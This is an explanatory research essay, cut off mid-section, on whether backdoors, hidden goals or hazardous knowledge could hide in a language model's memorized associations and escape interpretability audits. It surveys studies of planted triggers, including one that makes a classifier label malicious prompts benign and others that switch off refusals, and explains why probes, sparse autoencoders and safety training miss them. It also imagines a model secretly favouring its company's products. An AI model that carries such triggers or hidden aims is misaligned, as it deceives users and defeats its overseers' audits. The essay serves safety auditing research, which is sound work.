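# Whether safety-relevant goals or hazardous knowledge could hide inside memorized associations

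## How a language model stores facts, and why an audit of its algorithms leaves them unread

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Predicting well requires many specific facts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that Michael Jordan played basketball, and that the plural of "child" is "children". Most of these facts can't be inferred from anything else the model could have learned. A link like this is called a memorized association: it connects a particular input to a particular output that no general rule available to the model would predict. A large set of these associations forms a lookup table, a function that no rule shorter than the list of its entries can describe.

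Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks from their inner workings. Its researchers have had some success explaining the general procedures a model follows, but much less explaining how it looks up a fact. A hidden trigger for bad behavior, a concealed goal or a piece of dangerous technical knowledge might be stored among harmless facts and in the same form, and a safety auditor who studied only the procedures would miss it. How likely that is depends a good deal on how the model stores facts.

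### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they last only while the model is processing that text. The weights are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next, so the model's permanent knowledge is stored in them.

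Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the token "Jordan" can include information from the earlier token "Michael". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, called a "feed-forward layer" in older papers) processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector after layer i, r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ is the vector before it, and a⁽ⁱ⁾ and m⁽ⁱ⁾ are what attention and the MLP add. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

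Directions in the residual stream correspond to properties of the text, which researchers call features. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, likens each one to a slider that the layers push up or down, and works through an idealized case with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head, one of the units in the attention part, copies the *Michael* feature to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into a *Michael Jordan* feature, which raises *plays basketball* and *Chicago Bulls player*. Another head carries the result to the last position, where the model needs it to print "basketball".

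Beckmann contrasts this with an image network that detects circles. That network's weights describe a pattern to look for, and it reports only what is already in the picture, whereas "basketball" was not in the prompt and came from the weights. Any multiplication by a weight matrix can be read either way, so an auditor cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether a layer is recognizing something or recalling it. Beckmann proposes measuring how much of the weight feeding an output feature comes from its single largest input, but leaves testing this measure on trained models to others.

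### Keys and values

The standard account of MLP storage comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP layer is

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming vector. Each kᵢ is a key, the input pattern that selects a stored entry, and each vᵢ is the value that entry writes into the model's activations. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and the function f typically turns a poor match into zero or nearly zero. Each key and its value together make up one neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sketches an idealized case in which a neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large weight links it to "in San Francisco".

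Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a trained model with 16 layers and 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training passages that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to describe any patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface forms, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", and keys in the higher layers to subjects, such as television shows. But a layer's prediction came from the sum of many entries. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the keys in a layer, which is hundreds of entries, and in at least about 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single entry in it.

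The mathematics of storage suggests why. Suppose one matrix W stores many facts, each as a key vector kⱼ paired with a value vector vⱼ. A classic method, the Hebbian memory, adds up one product per fact: W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ. Multiplying W by the key kᵢ then gives the wanted value, vᵢ(kᵢ · kᵢ), plus a term vⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ) for every other fact whose key is not at right angles to kᵢ. Retrieval works as long as the wanted value exceeds this cross-talk by some margin. In general, each weight combines contributions from every fact.

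*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an MLP is exactly such a memory under a suitable measure of similarity between keys. It also gives a lower bound on the number of parameters needed to store a table of facts. With K keys and V possible values there are Vᴷ different tables, so a model that can hold any of them needs at least on the order of K log V parameters. Trained language models come close to this limit, which they could not do if each fact had its own neuron, because that would take far too many parameters per fact. An efficient store therefore has to let its entries overlap, which makes them hard to read one at a time.

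Experiments on trained models give less uniform results than the theory. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person or place however the prompt mentions it. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they found neurons that passed their test for 131 of 200 popular entities. Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to about 12 percent of its normal level and left recall of facts about Trump almost unchanged. Six other models showed the effect more weakly. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It re-examines the "knowledge neurons" that an earlier method had identified as storing facts, and finds that the method picks largely the same neurons for "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Silencing the top twenty raised the probability of the right answer by 8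 percentage points on average, which would be surprising if they stored it.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested whole layers. They let the model process the name "Angela Merkel" in only a few chosen layers, fed the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still gave German as her mother tongue. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. It seems that facts in general have no single findable location in the model, though some famous keys do.

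### What an auditor can read

Researchers often study model internals with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one specified property from a model's activations. Anthropic has used such probes to flag when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave. To use a probe, the auditor has to know which property to look for. This isn't necessary with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. People or other models then work out what each entry stands for. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The MLP's own keys may be nearly as interpretable as these features, if *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*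 (2025) is right.

Such dictionaries encourage the hope of enumerative safety, which means showing that a model is safe by listing everything it represents and finding nothing dangerous. Anthropic first proposed this in a 2022 paper on superposition, the way networks represent more features than they have neurons. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes how the approach got its name. The 2022 paper acknowledged that a model of the world will represent unsavory things, and that the useful claim would be subtler, such as that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) supports this. It reports features for deception, sycophancy and dangerous information in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A model presumably needs most of these to understand a crime novel, and the paper warns that their mere existence should not change anyone's view of how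 dangerous the model is.

An algorithm-level audit has the more modest aim of explaining a model's general computations, and it leaves fact lookup unexplained. For example, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons that mattered for the answer and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. So the model does go from city to state to capital, and one can check each step by interfering with it. The circuit includes the link from "Dallas" to "Texas" without showing why the model makes it.

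### An attempt to open the box

In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain such a link at the level of neurons. They deliberately chose a narrow task, in which Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, had to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. The team kept only athletes for whom the model put more than half its probability on the right sport. They chose people because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport, so the model must respond to the combination.

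The circuit's first and last stages were fairly easy to understand. Layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of an athlete's name at the name's last position. MLP layers 2 to 6, about 50,000 neurons in all, turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. Later attention heads, mainly one, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. Replacing everything from layer 16 onward with a fixed linear readout lowered accuracy only from 100 to 98 percent. The text before the name had little effect, which suggests that the model looks up an athlete's sport whenever the name appears, whether or not the prompt is about sport.

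That left the five MLP layers in the middle. On their own, these layers still gave correct answers for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names. Google DeepMind tested two explanations of how they did this.

On the simpler account, single neurons recognize full names. A neuron that computes ReLU(*is Michael* + *is Jordan* − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, is active only when both names are present. To save space, each neuron would handle many athletes and each athlete would use many neurons, and the errors would cancel out in the sum. If this were right, the five layers should work in parallel, without building on one another, and the same neurons should matter for every fact about a given athlete. Both predictions failed. Cutting the connections between the layers caused clear damage, and across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered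 for one fact were almost unrelated to those that mattered for another. The team also measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its response to each half would predict. The neurons that write directly to the sport readout computed a median of only about 23 percent of the total effect of this extra response on the readout, and earlier layers computed the rest.

Under the other account, "hash and lookup", the early layers scramble each name into a distinct code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and the later layers match codes to sports. Pure scrambling ignores what the names mean, so a probe should do no better than chance on the early layers and improve suddenly where the matching begins. Instead, the probe's accuracy was already about 50 percent before the first of these layers (chance is 33 percent) and rose fairly smoothly, with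 a larger step at layer 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than invented combinations, although pure scrambling would affect both equally. However, the layers did break up much of the simple additive structure of the names, as scrambling should. The team judged the strong version of the account false and could neither prove nor rule out a weaker one.

The team found one neuron with an obvious role. It responded more to baseball players than to others, separating the two groups with a score of 89 percent, where guessing would score 50. Removing it made the model noticeably worse on baseball players. The neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". After six or seven months of full-time work, the team stopped without having explained how the lookup works. The small dataset may have made this harder, because many different explanations can fit 1,500 facts when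 there are 50,000 neurons.

### Why the table may be the whole explanation

After the attempt failed, Google DeepMind's team argued that pure memorization tasks have none of the structure that researchers usually look for. The team distinguishes two kinds of feature. A microfeature is specific to one example or a few, such as *is Michael Jordan*. A macrofeature is a property that many examples share and that can support a general rule, such as an edge in a picture. In a pure memorization task, earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how often each answer occurs. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers is almost no help in working out where Donovan Mitchell plays.

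In a pure memorization task, no macrofeature available to the model helps to predict the answer, because the model could otherwise use it to make informed guesses about new cases. We usually explain an algorithm by breaking it into steps whose intermediate results a person can understand. In a memorization task, those results can only be macrofeatures irrelevant to the answer (such as *first name is George*, which is still present after all five layers) or mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might amount to 3 × *is LeBron James* + 1 × *is Aaron Judge* + …, with a term for every athlete, which is already a small lookup table. Each layer is a sum of such tables, and so is the whole network. Training has found weights that make the total correct, and a complete explanation of how they do so is the full lookup table.

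The team acknowledges that any network can be described as a table in this way if its list of inputs is finite. But a network that only memorizes has no better description, whereas one that recognizes images can also be described in terms of edges and shapes. The argument doesn't rule out other kinds of structure. For instance, many neurons might each contribute weak evidence that together produces an answer. But the team saw no efficient way to search for such patterns and doubted that finding one would help. They thought it more promising to trace an answer back to the training examples behind it, which would explain why the entry is there but not how it works.

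I would read the entity cells found in 2026 as compatible with all this.

The Obama neuron responds to one entity, so it detects a microfeature. It shows where the stored entry for Obama begins, but it provides no rule for deriving the entry's contents.

Few real tasks are pure memorization, however. The team calls the common case memorization with rules of thumb, and gives the English plural as an example. Adding "s" is usually right, but a model has to memorize "children" separately. Where two properties of a thing nearly always go together, a model can also store both in less space than it would need to store them separately. Athletes' names were not quite a pure case either, since a surname alone gives some hint of the sport, and the name's cultural origin may too. Where a rule of thumb exists, there are macrofeatures that an auditor may find, but the exceptions remain as opaque as purely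 memorized facts.

### The closed box, and what might be inside it

The team advised against trying to explain the lookup any further. Researchers already treat a model's token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to single tokens at the start, as a big table that needs no explanation, and study what the model does with them. The early MLP layers could be treated the same way, as a table for names of several tokens. Researchers would study what the resulting vectors represent and which later computations use them, but not how the lookup works. For athletes, this would miss little. The early layers take in hardly any of the text before the name, so they can't be doing much else there, and the team expected most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and later layers. They noted in passing that without understanding the mechanism, it is hard to be sure one has found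 every fact the layers supply.

The advice seems harder to accept if someone has put an entry in the table on purpose. For example, a model might answer questions about capitals correctly, telling a user who suggests Sydney as the capital of Australia that it is Canberra. But when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. This hidden conditional behavior is a backdoor. The trigger is the input that activates it, here "Quartz ledger:", and the payload is the resulting behavior, here agreeing with the user's mistake. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. If the model agreed with the mistake on 188 of 200 such prompts, the rate would be 94 percent. The rate doesn't measure how the model behaves without the trigger, when it may be as accurate as any other model. Researchers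 who want to test an audit deliberately train models with known flaws like this one, and call them model organisms.

Suppose an auditor traces how this model answers a thousand ordinary questions about capitals. The traces will show a country, a lookup and a capital. If the trigger acts as a key in the formula above, then x · k is too small to matter on all thousand prompts and the value adds almost nothing, so the entry stays in the weights without showing up in the activations. No general rule connects quartz or ledgers with agreeing to falsehoods, just as no general rule predicts an irregular plural, so an auditor who understood everything else about the model would have no reason to expect the link.

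A trigger is the easiest of the three candidates to picture in such a table. A hidden objective, an undisclosed aim that shapes a model's behavior, is much harder to picture there because it has to guide choices in situations that nobody listed beforehand. Hazardous knowledge is made of facts, which a table can store, but a fact may be harmless until something combines it with others. What would each candidate have to store, what would it have to compute, and is the dangerous part in what the audit leaves unread?

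## Backdoors as stored associations

A backdoor must recognize its trigger, which can be any string, and then produce the payload. In the formula for MLP storage, recognition corresponds to the key and the payload to the value, and a model may handle the two differently. For example, a model that switches to French after a certain Latin phrase had to memorize the phrase but could use its existing ability to write French.

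Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, point out that a model answers in Spanish when an ordinary prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and that mechanically this is something like a backdoor. But you can predict the Spanish from a general rule, that the model follows the user's instructions, while no such rule connects a Latin phrase to French, so that link is a memorized association. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the rest of a backdoor is memorized.

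Several of these experiments use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The change of language is easy to measure.

### From nine tokens to French

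Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the Gaperon model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model splits the three Latin words into nine tokens. The team relied on activation patching, which takes three runs. In one run the model reads an English text followed by the trigger. In another, random noise replaces the trigger's token vectors. The last run repeats the noisy one, except that a single component gets its activation from the run with the trigger. If this brings back the French, that component carries the signal. The score is

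recovery = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise) × 100%

where D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. The team averaged over 100 prompts.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads move information about the nine tokens to the position of the last one. Many heads contribute, with the strongest accounting for about 3 percent of the effect and the top ten for 20 to 25 percent. The signal then stays at that position through the middle of the network, mostly without further processing. In layer 31, the MLP converts it into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62 percent of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22 percent on average, but this varied a lot between prompts, and the team couldn't establish what that layer does. The early part resembles how Pythia's first layers combine the tokens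 of an athlete's name.

The backdoor doesn't require the exact nine-token string. The trigger worked on 98.9 percent of prompts with its three words in the original order, on at least 96 percent in four of the five other orders, and on 69.8 percent when the word order was completely reversed. But when the team shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model preferred French on only 12 percent of prompts. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word and then add the words together, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So the model seems to have memorized three words and the fact that they occur together.

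The middle of the trigger signal's route through the model is the most worrying part for an auditor. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. Corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout. The team concludes that the signal travels at right angles to the model's ordinary language direction.

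That conclusion is somewhat stronger than their evidence. When they tried to measure the angle directly, they found that the ordinary French direction is poorly defined between layers 16 and 29, because different sentence pairs give different directions. As they acknowledge, this means those layers have no stable axis for the signal to be at right angles to. A probe trained on ordinary French still misses the trigger's signal for many layers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use one to predict French output.

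The whole circuit also runs through one position. Replacing the activations there, at a single layer, with those from a corrupted run removed all of the French preference when the corruption was noise and around 95 percent of it when the corruption was common English words. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions late in the network had almost no effect. This is partly due to the setup, since the trigger was at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and the signal had to end up there. The more informative findings are that the signal arrives by about layer 7 and that no later layer reads it again from the earlier tokens.

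Corrupting the single bottleneck to remove a backdoor can turn the model's output into nonsense, because the same position carries everything else the model needs to predict its next word.

### Machinery shared with ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the same models, starting from their output. They tested whether a trigger uses the attention heads that a model normally uses to track which language to write in. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To find "trigger heads", they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing one of ten made-up Latin phrases of the same length. To find "language heads", they compared a context in the target language with an English one, both without triggers. In both cases they patched one head at a time and kept the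 ten with the largest effect on the next word.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap of the two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one. It ran from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so the two lists of ten shared between three and six heads. Random lists would score below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. The models also used many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads aren't a by-product of planting the backdoors.

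The finding that the trigger uses the ordinary language heads is compatible with the finding that ordinary language probes can't detect its signal, because the two mostly concern different depths. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger's representation forms early, within the first eighth of the 8-billion-parameter model's layers. The three heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes are least able to detect the signal. Kulumba and colleagues agree that the last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. Both sets of data are consistent with a memorized key that produces an unfamiliar signal in the middle layers, which shared machinery then processes at the end.

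Lasnier and colleagues found strong heads in the late layers, while Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the final MLP and to attention in layer 17. The teams used different baselines and scored different outputs, which may explain the disagreement.

Lasnier and colleagues also say that triggers don't form new circuits, but the overlap between trigger heads and language heads seems too small to support that claim. Between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads. A top-ten list would probably also omit the early heads that assemble the phrase, because each is weak on its own.

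Backdoors with a more harmful payload show a hint of the same pattern. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers that stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, then examined the model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations that goes with declining a request. Its size at each layer was so close to that in clean models that they judged it unusable for detection. The model can still refuse in the normal way, and the trigger only determines whether it does.

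### What the key responds to

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether a trigger still works after changes other than rearranging its words. The experiment used a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with an adapter, a compact set of extra weights that specializes a model for one task. The task was to label user prompts as malicious or benign. The backdoor made the model label any prompt benign if it began with a citation of one section of RFC 8472, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

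Lelle expected the adapter to learn a structural pattern, such as "any technical authority followed by a section number", because that would take less space than a specific string. He put 42 candidate prefixes from ten categories in front of the malicious test prompts and measured how often the model classified the prompts as benign. With the most heavily poisoned adapter, this happened 100 percent of the time for the trained trigger, 96 percent for citations of other RFCs with a section number, and 90 percent for RFC citations without one. Citations of other authorities, such as ISO and NIST standards, reached only 17 percent, even when they had exactly the same structure. Section numbers alone reached 5 percent and random rare phrases 3 percent. Changing the capitalization or spacing of the trained trigger made no difference.

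The adapter had therefore attached the payload to the token "RFC", regardless of the structure around it. In an adapter trained on fewer planted examples, the exact trigger worked 53 percent of the time and other RFC citations only 26 percent, so the association seems to have started close to the literal string and broadened later.

It is hard to predict which part of a trigger a model will learn to respond to. When Lelle planted the same citation in Llama 3.2 1B, the model learned to respond to the word "per" at the start, and any prefix beginning with a lowercase "per" set off the payload about 90 percent of the time. A different trigger, made of common English words, produced a key that needed several of the words together, depended on capitalization, and did not carry over to any of the other categories.

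Strictly speaking, a key like "any RFC" is a short rule covering thousands of inputs, not a single entry in a table. An auditor might well find the macrofeature "cites an RFC" in the model, but would have no reason to find it suspicious. The link from RFCs to the label "benign" is arbitrary, and nothing about RFCs suggests that it exists. An auditor who tested technical citations in general would also miss this link unless the tests happened to include an RFC.

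### The switch between trigger and payload

If the key and the payload are separate, something between them should indicate that the trigger is present, and researchers should be able to set it by hand. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did so in *Backdoor Attribution* for three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One changed the label on news stories from "World" to "Sports", one produced a fixed refusal, and one made the model comply with harmful requests.

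They recorded each attention head's average output on triggered prompts, then inserted these averages, one head at a time, while the model read clean prompts. They ranked the heads by causal effect, measured as how much more likely each insertion made the payload. To check the ranking, they silenced the top heads on triggered prompts. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to get a "backdoor vector", which they could add to or subtract from the residual stream at one layer.

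| Model | Payload | Attack success rate | After silencing 32 heads | After subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

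Silencing about 3 percent of the heads lowered the attack success rate by over 90 percent in two of the six cases, though the paper's summary presents this as the general result. The vector is better evidence of a switch. Adding it to prompts without a trigger raised the attack success rate from zero to between 27 and 100 percent, depending on the backdoor, while vectors built from random heads had very little effect. The original vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27, which suggests that it represents the presence of the trigger rather than the words of the payload.

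A replication, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that these numbers overstate how well the method works. For the fixed refusal, the attack success rate counts only the exact sentence that the model learned. With 32 heads silenced, the Llama model often said "We are sorry" instead of the "I am sorry" it had been trained to say, and the metric counted this as a cure. Counting every kind of refusal reduced the apparent success from about 30 percent to 1 percent. For the vector, success fell from 95 percent to 46 percent on Llama and from 75 percent to 28 percent on Qwen when measured by how many good answers came back.

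This result counts against the removal method, but it is also evidence about the value side of the association. If the trigger had selected one stored sentence, damaging the entry should have produced either that sentence or a normal answer. Instead, the model refused in different words. The trigger seems to put the model into a general refusing state that it already had from its safety training, and the exact wording seems to be a small addition.

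The location of the switch varies from case to case. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling one well-chosen attention head can lower the attack success rate by 38 to 60 percent, far more than any one head contributed in Gaperon. Lelle traced his backdoor to the MLPs in the middle and later layers. Patching the output matrix of these MLPs, which holds the values in the key-value picture, cut the response to the trigger from 73 to 3 percent, while patching one of the attention matrices made no meaningful difference. *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, an earlier study of backdoors that switch a model to toxic language, pointed to the MLPs in the early layers. These studies differ in their models, payloads and ways of planting the backdoor, so it would be unwise to tell an auditor to look in any particular layer.

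Researchers can also mistake a feature that detects the trigger for one that causes the triggered behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and looked for features that distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary text and from plain requests to translate. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found nearly perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Only the residual-stream features gave them much control over the behavior, and the attention and MLP features had almost no effect. In one case, removing a set of residual-stream features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent, and adding one of them to prompts without a trigger produced French 89 percent of the time.

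For German, however, removing features from the same autoencoders, which the team had trained on text with extra examples of the triggers, could stop the German completely, but adding one never produced any. The team points out that German made up less than 1 percent of Gaperon's training text. That small share can't be the whole reason adding features failed, because autoencoders trained on text without triggers contained a feature that reliably produced German.

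### What further training does to the entry

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors a central concern in AI safety. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and found that the behavior could survive standard safety training. The key-value formula suggests a reason. When training adjusts a value vᵢ, the size of the change is proportional to f(x · kᵢ). If safety training never includes the trigger, f(x · kᵢ) stays close to zero for the backdoor's entry, so the training has almost no direct effect on that entry.

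Later experiments have had more mixed results. Training backdoored models to talk like a pirate, without showing them the trigger, removed the backdoor behavior from many of them, including replications of *Sleeper Agents*. Some backdoors are more robust, especially when planted by training all of the model's weights. For these, pirate training reduced the behavior by only about a quarter on average before the model lost a tenth of its math performance. *Sleeper Agents* also reported that backdoors persist more in larger models, but later tests with a different kind of training did not clearly confirm this.

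The pirate result bears on how backdoors are stored, because changing how a model talks should not affect a perfectly isolated entry. When researchers made a model memorize the answers to a standard multiple-choice test and then gave it the same pirate training, it forgot very little. So at least some backdoors are more fragile than plain memorized facts, perhaps because they depend on parts of the model that the new training changes.

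Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a small number of poisoned documents, nearly constant across model sizes, is enough to plant an association.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested more directly whether entries are isolated. They used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families and eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. The backdoors came in four pairs, which switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to uppercase or lowercase, or produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"). They then removed one backdoor at a time by briefly training the model on texts in which its trigger was followed by ordinary text. If each backdoor were a separate entry, this should have left the other seven unaffected.

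Removing one backdoor often removed or weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that change capitalization also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this. In Gaperon, removing one of the language backdoors learned in pretraining also removed the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor, which the team had added much later. But removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected the fixed-sentence ones, whose attack success rate stayed near 100 percent.

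To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on a given trigger. They compared these changes with those produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the changes were, the lower the remaining attack success rate, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The relation looked like a threshold. A backdoor kept working until the changes were similar enough to those from its own removal, then failed quickly.

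The backdoors might overlap in their payloads or in their triggers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Shared machinery for the payloads would fit the close link between French and German. The triggers may also have something in common, because each consisted of three odd words in the middle of normal text, and the models may have learned to ignore odd words. Bouger and colleagues raise this second possibility, and Antoun and colleagues provide some independent support for it. They found features that respond to both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, but none in the 1-billion-parameter model.

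The persistence of the fixed-sentence backdoors could mean that the payload has to be memorized too when the model has no existing behavior to reuse. A model can already write German or refuse a request, but it has no general tendency to say that its name is Bob. Bouger and colleagues instead suggest that these backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Nobody seems to have tested which explanation is right.

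### What an audit of the algorithms would find

An algorithm-level audit of Gaperon would have a good chance of finding the mechanism that the French trigger uses. Lasnier and colleagues identified the language heads from ordinary text alone, and they found the same heads for languages without any trigger. An auditor could likewise find out how a model refuses requests. But both mechanisms produce intended behavior, and understanding them perfectly wouldn't reveal that a Latin phrase can also activate them.

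The audit would miss the memorized trigger. In Gaperon, the early heads that assemble the trigger had almost no effect even when the model read the same nine tokens in scrambled order, so an auditor would notice nothing on a normal sample of text. If the auditor also leaves the early layers unexplained, as Google DeepMind's team proposed for facts, the unexplained part of the model would include the place where the phrase becomes a signal.

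Antoun and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained sparse autoencoders on text with every trigger removed, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the phrase. The autoencoders still learned the mechanism that produces the payload, including features at layer 15 that could make the model write in French 91 percent of the time and in German 93 percent. Other features at this layer responded to the triggers, with detection scores of up to 82 percent for French and 91 percent for German. An auditor would have these features too, but the team could identify them only by running prompts that contained the triggers. The autoencoders also missed part of the mechanism connecting the trigger to the payload. When the team replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the autoencoders that had produced the most French and German, the French trigger worked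 on only 16 percent of prompts and the German trigger on none.

The result at layer 26 was more encouraging. The triggers still worked after the rebuilding, and removing selected features cut the French from 75 to 39 percent and the German from 92 to 39 percent. But the team again needed triggered prompts to choose the features, which the auditor it set out to imitate would not have.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads that control a known behavior while the model is in use, since a trigger that reuses existing circuits must eventually act through them. For a language switch, this would detect the trigger only late in the network, at about the point where the output is already set to be French. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits or need new ones.

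## Whether a hidden goal can be stored as a list of associations

A hidden objective is harder to store as a list of associations than a backdoor is. For example, a model that secretly favors its company's products has to do so when a user asks about laptops or wants two contracts compared, and in conversations unlike any in its training data.

Storing a hidden goal among memorized facts could mean three things. The model could store a table of situations and what to do in each. It could store a short cue, such as "favor the company", that directs its existing planning abilities. Or it could have a general motive and store only the facts that the motive uses, such as which products the company sells.

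### How big a table of actions would be

Take a table that covers a million situations and spends ten bits on each action. Ten bits can pick out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, so the table needs

1,000,000 × 10 = 10,000,000 bits

or 1.25 megabytes. This is the K log V count for storing facts again, with K = 1,000,000 and V = 1,024. Size isn't the obstacle. Even if each parameter held only one bit, the table would take up about an eighth of one percent of a model with 8 billion parameters.

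A million situations is very few, because just twenty yes-or-no properties (is the user a business customer, has the user mentioned a rival, and so on) combine into 2²⁰ situations, or about 1.05 million. Forty properties give about 1.1 trillion, and the table grows to 11 trillion bits. The model would also have to learn every entry separately, since in pure memorization learning one doesn't help with another. In a situation that isn't on the list, a model relying on the table would have to guess, and would choose the right action about once in a thousand tries.

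To do better in a new situation, the model has to use some property that the new situation shares with old ones, which is a macrofeature. So a model that pursues a goal competently in new situations can't rely on a table alone, and an algorithm-level audit has something to find, though it may still miss it. The argument doesn't cover goals that need only a handful of actions. For example, a model could use fifty table entries to praise one politician whenever any of fifty phrases comes up, though it's debatable whether that is a goal or just fifty backdoors.

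### Why a cue or a set of facts escapes the count

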